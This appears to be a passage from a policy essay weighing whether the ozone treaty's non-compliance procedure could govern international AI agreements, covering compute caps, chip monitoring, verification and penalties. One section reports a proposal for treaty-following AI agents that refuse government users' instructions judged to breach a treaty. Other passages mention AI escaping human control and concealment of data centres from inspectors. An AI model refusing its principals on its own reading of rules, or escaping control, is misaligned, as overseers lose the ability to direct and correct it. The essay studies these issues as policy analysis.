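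Scher and colleagues defend putting all this in writing. They argue that states already act this way, citing the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In their view, an explicit clause lets governments know what to expect and sets some limits on such action.

Countries outside the treaty could face the same attacks. Members would also normally refuse to sell these countries AI chips or chipmaking machines, while chip sales between members would normally be allowed. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to remove or disable its large chip clusters and equipment for making advanced chips.

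Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the will for such a treaty. They sketch a possible path towards it that starts with a joint American and Chinese declaration, followed by secure communication channels, yearly confidential disclosures, and advance notice of large training runs. The first steps carry no penalties.

### A shorter agreement with an easier exit

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) assumes a similar limit on training but much weaker enforcement. In its scenario, the NATO countries and China have signed, and none of them can switch off another's chips. A breach might lead to sanctions or reach the Security Council. But great powers would face only minor material penalties, so their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputation.

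His subject is how the limits should end. He looked at earlier arms and environmental treaties, including the ozone treaty, and found none that specified the conditions under which it would lapse altogether. His plan would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The member states would have to agree to the conditions. If they could not, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

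A country could withdraw at four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. The event Finke had in mind was an outsider acquiring enough chips to catch up and starting to build a data centre. The fastest such data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would have time to respond.

Finke and Scher and colleagues at MIRI disagree about what keeps a country within the rules. Finke thinks a government is more likely to cheat if it has no lawful way out. Scher and colleagues fear that if one country leaves to build superintelligence, others will follow, so they attach serious consequences to leaving. Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted to exceed the limit could give notice, argue about whether its reasons were good enough, and be free of the limit before an investigation had got far.

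### Trade only with certified countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed using trade in a different way. A new international organisation would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify whole jurisdictions rather than companies or models. To keep its certificate, a country would have to write the standards into its law and enforce them.

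The organisation would audit national regulators to find breaches, much as the United Nations' civil aviation agency checks how well countries supervise their airlines, and would decide whether each country passed. The other members would impose the penalties. Their laws would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and they could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions.

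The ozone treaty's trade ban applies to countries that have not joined. A certification scheme would also apply to a country that joined and then stopped enforcing the rules, because that country could lose its certificate. However, the proposal does not cover military AI, and customs officers would need a way to tell whether an imported product had used AI from an uncertified country.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

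The legal researchers Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi suggested in *Treaty-Following AI* (2025) that states could build compliance into the AI systems that governments use. States would agree to deploy only AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that obey their users unless an instruction would violate a specified treaty.

For example, an agent that issued import licences for refrigerant gases would stop once the country had used up its yearly limit, even if a minister told it to continue. The agent would find the problem and make at least the first decision about what the treaty required. The consequence would be a refusal before any breach occurred.

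This moves the compliance problem to an earlier stage, because other countries would have to be sure that a government's agents really worked this way. A government could show inspectors one model and secretly use another, or give the task to a person. To check for a second model, inspectors would need to know where the country's chips are and what they are running.

### What inspectors could find

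*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for monitoring AI hardware and examines at what facility size each method stops working. It divides monitoring into watching known chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones.

They think the known chips are manageable. Inspectors can use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check whether the results match. If doubts remain, inspectors can have the power cut. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and three companies make the high-speed memory.

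Hidden chips are the weak point. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Researchers could probably trace many of the rest with further work, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not always reveal where it is.

Large data centres can be recognised by their cooling equipment. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. The table shows how long facilities of different sizes would need to reach two proposed limits. The times are calculated from Scher and colleagues' estimate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP, on the assumption that larger clusters work just as efficiently.

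| H100s or equivalent | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large plant | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Towers or large chillers, odd on a building this small | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 4 months | 320 years |

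The limit negotiators choose therefore determines how small a facility inspectors must be able to find. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre, that ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. To break that limit within a year, a country would need a site with more than 30,000 H100s, which is hard to miss unless it is disguised. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop many more training runs, but a country could break it in four months with hardware in a shipping container that no satellite would pick out.

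Deliberate concealment makes these problems worse. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think a site near 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. Their figures come from open research, and intelligence agencies may be able to produce better ones.

Inspection also gets harder over time. According to Scher and colleagues, better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's amount each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. A treaty that began with the higher limit would have to lower it a thousandfold by then to keep blocking the same model, and its inspectors would have to look for containers instead of industrial sites.

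This is the main reason MIRI's draft restricts research as well as hardware. But research is harder to watch than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. They admit that a handful of people developing a new approach on common hardware could escape notice.

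The draft also concentrates on training rather than on what finished models do. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously do much to advance AI research. Newer models do, so inspectors would now also need to know what the permitted chips are being used for, which the draft treats as harder to verify.

### From consultation to force

The table lists responses from mildest to harshest. Treaty-following AI is missing because it is meant to prevent breaches. States using it would still need one of these responses if a government switched to a different model.

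| Text | Who is bound | Who judges a breach | Furthest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify | The members, in consultation | Recommendations and negotiation |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Companies that volunteer | Readers of the published reports | Public criticism |
| White House accord | Six companies | Auditors they hire and their own board committees | None stated |
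| Finke's agreement | States | Not specified | Lost reputation, possibly sanctions |
| Certification scheme | States, through their regulators | A new international organisation | Loss of trade in AI products and chips |
| MIRI's draft treaty | States, with attacks on outsiders also allowed | The United States and China, or a single member acting alone | Military attack |

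## Would a managerial procedure suit AI agreements?

The ozone procedure would fall roughly in the middle of that range, harsher than consultation but much milder than force. Others have already looked to the treaty for lessons on digital technology. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) recommends the treaty's mix of incentives and penalties for holding states accountable for what they do online. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is more cautious. It suggests that AI governance could use similar methods, but attributes the treaty's success to clear scientific agreement on the danger, available substitutes, and money for poorer countries. It adds that AI develops faster, involves more kinds of actors, and affects competition more immediately.

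### Why a state would break the rules

Chayes and Chayes blamed most breaches on unclear rules, incapacity and the time that change takes. AI agreements would face all three problems. To keep its companies' training runs under a limit, a government would need a law, staff who understand data centres, and honest figures from firms that know far more than it does. Some of the rules would be hard to apply. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research that would "dramatically reduce" the computation needed for general AI, but allows research on specific uses such as drug discovery. Many projects would fall between the two, so the draft sets up an office to answer researchers' questions about the boundary and to move it when circumstances change. Even the harshest of the proposals thus includes some of what the managerial school recommends.

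The case against a managerial procedure follows from the argument by Downs and colleagues that deeper agreements create a greater temptation to cheat. Exceeding its CFC limit gave Russia time and kept its old factories open, but didn't make it more powerful than its neighbours. A state that exceeds a training limit might end up with the best AI system in the world. Poverty is also unlikely to be its reason for doing so, since 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would cost about $3 billion at the price Scher and colleagues give.

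States might also cheat out of fear. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that when verification is weak, a state has more reason to cheat before its rivals do. Reports and regular explanations could calm such fears, but only if the other side could check them.

Incapacity therefore seems a likely cause of breaches of most AI duties, but it seems a poor explanation for a large training run that exceeds an agreed cap.

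### What a breach costs before anyone cures it

Bosnia's 2003 plan let it exceed the treaty's limits on CFC consumption by a total of about 465 ODP-tonnes over four years, or about 0.15 per cent of what the formerly communist countries had consumed in 1986 alone. The extra harm was tiny and stopped growing once Bosnia's imports fell, so a remedy that took several years was good enough.

A training run produces a model that its developer can copy and keep using. A state that exceeded a limit on training could return to compliance the next day and still have the model. If the model can help someone make a biological weapon, or escapes human control, a single breach may do more harm than any later plan could repair.

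However, not every breach would be so serious. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, which is why they suggest a low limit. A run 5 per cent over such a limit would probably add little danger, and treating it as an emergency would be foolish. This is the best argument for managing even some breaches of a cap. The argument depends on knowing how large the run was and what the model can do.

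### What the other members could see

Atmospheric measurements took several years to reveal the illegal CFC-11. A hidden training run leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere. It uses electricity and gives off heat, but a state could hide these signs by putting the data centre inside a power plant or pumping the heat into a large body of water, according to Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They want verification to catch a breach before the state gains any meaningful advantage. The ozone treaty's yearly reporting would fail that standard even if every government were honest, because a country may report a breach up to 21 months after it happens.

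Declared data centres would be easier to monitor than CFCs, because a large AI cluster is in one place, whereas a country's CFCs were in thousands of workshops, refrigerators and spray cans. Inspectors could also be there all the time. Scher and colleagues cite the American nuclear regulator, which keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. An AI committee with inspectors like these would know much more about declared sites than the ozone committee has ever known about a member's CFCs. Undeclared sites would remain the weak point, as Koopmanschap and Barten found.

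### What the members could offer or withhold

The ozone funds paid factories to switch to substitutes that did nearly the same job. A state that wants the most capable AI system has no such substitute and is unlikely to accept a grant to build a weaker one.

Members could also offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, as Scher and colleagues suggest. Members could own and make chips without fear of attack by other states. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes its model from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states that accept limits on weapons get access to peaceful nuclear technology and can lose it if they cheat. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi discuss deals in which the leading countries share AI's benefits with others, even rivals, but warn that it may be hard to hold the leaders to such a promise later.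 Developing countries had the same worry about the Multilateral Fund.

All these offers would appeal most to countries with few chips, which could not exceed a high cap anyway. The United States and China have plenty of chips. Each would most want restraint from the other, and no committee can provide that in stages.

Members could also withhold supplies. The Stimson Center cites a count of only 15 manufacturers of ozone-depleting substances when the treaty began. Even fewer companies make the most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to Scher and colleagues. Withholding chips from a country would therefore be easier to organise than a ban on CFC exports.

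But a supply ban would work slowly. Installed chips last for a few years without new supplies, whereas an old refrigerator needs occasional refills of gas. A ban announced during a training run wouldn't interrupt it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests quicker penalties, such as revoking the licences chips would need to operate, or making chips switch themselves off above a limit. Scher and colleagues also provide for remote deactivation, but think owners could probably get round today's remote monitoring.

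The threat would also be lopsided, because Nvidia is American and the United States has strong influence over the Taiwanese and Dutch firms in the supply chain. China has begun to make its own AI chips, but it would still lose far more from a ban than the United States would. The Chinese government is therefore unlikely to accept a ban as a neutral penalty.

### A data centre over the limit

Suppose an AI agreement copies the ozone procedure, including its meeting dates, and limits each training run to 10²⁷ FLOP. A company training a model on 100,000 H100s reaches the limit after about 117 days and continues the run. Its government finds out and writes to the secretariat, admitting that it has broken the agreement despite its best efforts.

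A case starts most quickly when a country admits its own non-compliance, because this avoids the three months that an accused country has to reply. Under the Ozone Secretariat's published text, the Committee considers the admission "as soon as practicable", which usually means at its next session. The Committee met on 18 and 19 July 2026, according to UNEP. The Ozone Secretariat's *Meeting information* (2026) lists its next session for 30–31 October and the Meeting of the Parties for 2–6 November. The previous Meeting closed on 7 November 2025.

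| State admits the breach | Committee considers it | Meeting decides by | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 November 2025 | 18–19 July 2026 | 6 November 2026 | Almost 12 months |
| 1 July 2026 | 18–19 July 2026 | 6 November 2026 | 4 months |
| 15 October 2026 | 30–31 October 2026 | 6 November 2026 | 3 weeks |

Because the Meeting decides once a year, an admission on a random day would wait about six months on average for a decision. The three-week case also needs some flexibility, because the Committee's report is due six weeks before the Meeting, which here means 21 September. But in 2025 the Parties adopted decisions that the Committee had proposed only a week earlier.

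The case could take much longer if another state had to complain. If the accused country never answered, a complaint made on 1 June 2026 might not reach the Committee until 1 December, after that year's Meeting had closed. A decision at the next Meeting, if it were held in November 2027, would come about 17 months after the complaint.

In the slowest of the three admission cases, the data centre could complete three more runs of the same length before the Meeting decided, two of them before the Committee first discussed the matter. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so China could take the lead if it trained freely for a year while the United States kept to the limit. Training also gets faster over time. At the rate Scher and colleagues estimate, a model that took this site 117 days to train would take it about 39 days a year later.

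The Meeting's first decision would probably find the state in breach, note its plan and issue a caution. Penalties take far longer. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12* records that North Korea exceeded its HCFC limits in 2019 and received its first caution in 2020, but the Parties did not suspend its HCFC trade until November 2025. If training costs kept falling at the same rate for those five years, the 117-day run would take about 12 hours by the end.

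The delay matters much less if the government stops the training run on the day it writes. Israel and Saint Vincent had both brought their consumption within their limits before the Parties considered their plans. But the ozone procedure would not require a government to stop at once, and it does not deal with the model that remains afterwards.

An AI committee could meet every month, or online at a day's notice, but politics might still prevent it from meeting. A dispute over the Eastern European seat kept the ozone committee from meeting in 2026 until an extraordinary Meeting of the Parties filled its empty places on 14 July, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 July 2026* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026) records that the Meeting took 50 minutes, once Uzbekistan had withdrawn its candidacy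 and the region had agreed on Azerbaijan. The dispute probably did little damage, because the Committee often holds its first session in the middle of the year anyway, but the Committee could not have met in an emergency that spring. On 5 November, the Secretariat's list of nominees for the following term again had a blank for Eastern Europe.

### Which duties resemble the ozone cases

A training cap is only one of the duties an AI agreement might contain. The right procedure depends on the duty:

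| Duty | Likely reason for a breach | Harm from waiting a year | Closest ozone case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly reports | No staff or poor records | Small | Developing countries' missing data |
| Passing a law or setting up a regulator | Slow parliament, weak ministry | Usually small | San Marino's missing licensing system |
| Making companies follow safety standards | Too few inspectors, unclear standards | Varies with the company | Kazakhstan's failure to ban certain imports |
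| Reporting a serious incident | Confusion or concealment | Possibly large | None |
| Keeping to a cap or ban on the most capable systems | Advantage or fear of a rival | Possibly irreversible | Hidden CFC-11 production, in part |

The first three duties fit the ozone procedure well. A country without an AI regulator needs people, training and a deadline, much as countries without an ozone office did. The country and a committee could agree, for example, that it would pass a law in the first year, hire inspectors in the second and audit its largest developers in the third. Aid could arrive in instalments as the country met each deadline. The Mauritanian case suggests that threatening to stop the aid would also help when the government could easily do what it had promised.

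It is harder to say whether a managerial procedure would suit incident reports. If an AI system has helped someone attack a power grid, the other members need to know within hours and can't wait months for a decision. But a committee could look into why a report came late. Perhaps the company didn't know whom to tell, or the law didn't say what counted as an incident. The ozone committee handles problems like these well. The procedure would be less suited to a government that hid an incident on purpose.

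A cap on the most capable AI systems has more in common with a limit on weapons than with the ozone treaty's limits on chemicals. Each side gains if both keep to it, but each may gain more by cheating while the other complies, and a side that discovers the other's cheating late could be seriously harmed.

### How arms treaties have dealt with suspected cheating

Arms treaties also start from declarations, but outside inspectors check them. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure it, seal it and watch it with cameras. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned the intermediate-range missiles of the Soviet Union and the United States, each country let the other station inspectors outside a former missile factory. Scher and colleagues describe how those inspectors could weigh any departing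 vehicle big enough to carry a missile, and X-ray some of them.

The worst inspection failures involved undeclared sites. Baker reports that the IAEA's original system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, and governments greatly strengthened the system afterwards. Many states have since accepted an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit suspicious sites much more easily, often after a tip from a national intelligence agency.

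Baker looked at the strongest widely used verification system for each of three kinds of treaty: nuclear non-proliferation treaties, American and Soviet or Russian arms limits, and test bans. He found no known major failures, and the systems detected all of the few known attempts at serious cheating. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because nobody can count undetected violations. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) argues that this gap allowed breaches and undermined efforts to strengthen the treaty.

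Arms treaties have been less successful at getting violators to comply again. The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT and went on to build nuclear weapons. Finke notes that the United Nations still doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. The United States accused Russia of developing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, Russia denied it, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Detecting the missile didn't save the treaty, but it let the Americans decide how to respond before the violation took them by surprise.

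An AI cap would need at least this much. A state that learned of a rival's large training run within days would still have most of the 117 days to object, threaten or prepare. The ozone procedure offers many ways to respond when an offending state cooperates, but it gives very little early warning of a breach by a state that doesn't.

### A mixed design

One could keep the ozone procedure for ordinary failures and add a fast track for grave breaches of a cap:

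| | Ordinary track | Fast track |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Late reports, missing laws, weak regulators, small overruns that a state reports itself | Large or hidden training runs, refusal to admit inspectors |
| First step | An explanation within three months | Stopping the run, and an explanation within days |
| Who handles it | A standing committee | Inspectors and a small council on permanent call |
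| What follows | A dated plan with money and training | Inspection of the site and control over the model |
| If the state does not cooperate | Loss of aid | Loss of chips and of access to foreign data centres |

Under the time limits in MIRI's draft, the fast track could bring in inspectors about two weeks after the complaint, even if the draft's council took a week to approve the inspection.

Self-submission would have to work differently than it does under the ozone treaty. A state that reports its own violation should be treated better than one that hides it, or states would have little reason to come forward. But if the penalty is too light, a company could train a forbidden model, have its government confess, and keep the model. An agreement could reduce the penalty for an honest admission while always requiring that the training run stop and that inspectors take control of the model.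 Even then, inspectors might never be sure they had found every copy.

Conditional benefits also need to be chosen carefully. Scher and colleagues would let members buy AI chips fairly freely but would restrict sales of the machines that make them, because they worry that a country might join, build its own chip industry and then leave. Its factories would keep producing after it had left. Chips suit a conditional scheme better because they last only a few years, so a member has to stay in good standing to keep its data centres up to date.

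The design would also have to settle who decides. The ozone Parties overruled Russia in 1995 by treating a decision with one objector as consensus. On a council of only the United States and China, the same rule would let the accuser decide alone. If the council needed both votes, the accused could block any decision. A larger council would avoid this deadlock, but the two countries would then have to let others judge them.

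Victor advised negotiators to settle strong duties and strong supervision together. Following that advice for AI would mean agreeing on the fast track and the cap at the same time. If governments adopted the cap first and left supervision to lawyers, as they did in Montreal, the countries most worried about being caught would help write the procedure.

### Secrecy, rivals and companies

Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a "security-transparency tradeoff", in which the checks that would reassure other states may also reveal secrets. A managerial procedure makes this worse in one respect, because a committee that asks why a run exceeded the limit may learn what the state was training and what for, while an inspector may only need to find out whether the run exceeded it. The ozone committee promises to keep confidential information to itself, but its members are governments, and in an AI committee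 some of them would be rivals.

Baker thinks states could manage the problem, as they did with nuclear weapons. Nearly all countries disclosed where their nuclear energy sites were, and the two superpowers even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. His optimism depends on methods for checking AI chips without exposing the software and data on them, which researchers still have to develop. Scher and colleagues would allow lighter physical inspection of sensitive military and intelligence sites and rely more on automated checks. They concede that other members might find this unfair. It would also mean fewer inspectors where a rival would most expect cheating.

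A great power might also ignore the procedure. The most powerful country to face a formal case before the ozone committee was Russia in the 1990s, when it badly needed foreign money. China never faced a formal case over CFC-11. A committee could publicly record breaches to add to the reputational pressure Finke relies on. But a government that thought it was about to gain a decisive lead over its rival might accept the embarrassment.

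The fact that companies develop AI is a less serious objection than it first appears. Companies also made CFCs, and the ozone treaty held governments responsible for them. Baker notes that nuclear agreements likewise restrict private firms. An AI procedure would have to move faster, however. A government can report its own breach only once it knows about it, so national law would have to require AI companies to report an overrun within days. Otherwise a company could finish training before its government found out. Governments would also need inspectors who could catch companies that didn't report overruns, and many countries would need help training them.

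Finally, states may refuse strict supervision. Széll observed that tight obligations tend to come with loose supervision, which suggests that states would also resist strict supervision of a demanding AI cap. Baker is more hopeful, because each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of a weaker one. IAEA inspections began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of their intermediate-range missiles before they allowed them for long-range ones. On this view, governments should set up a modest AI inspection system early, with powers they can expand quickly.

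The ozone case shows that a procedure that starts weak may also stay weak. The Parties revised it only lightly in 1998, and even after the CFC-11 affair the committee still can't inspect a country without an invitation. Nuclear inspectors got stronger powers because Iraq had come close to building a bomb. Governments that planned to tighten an AI agreement after its first serious failure would have to hope that this failure also stopped short of disaster.
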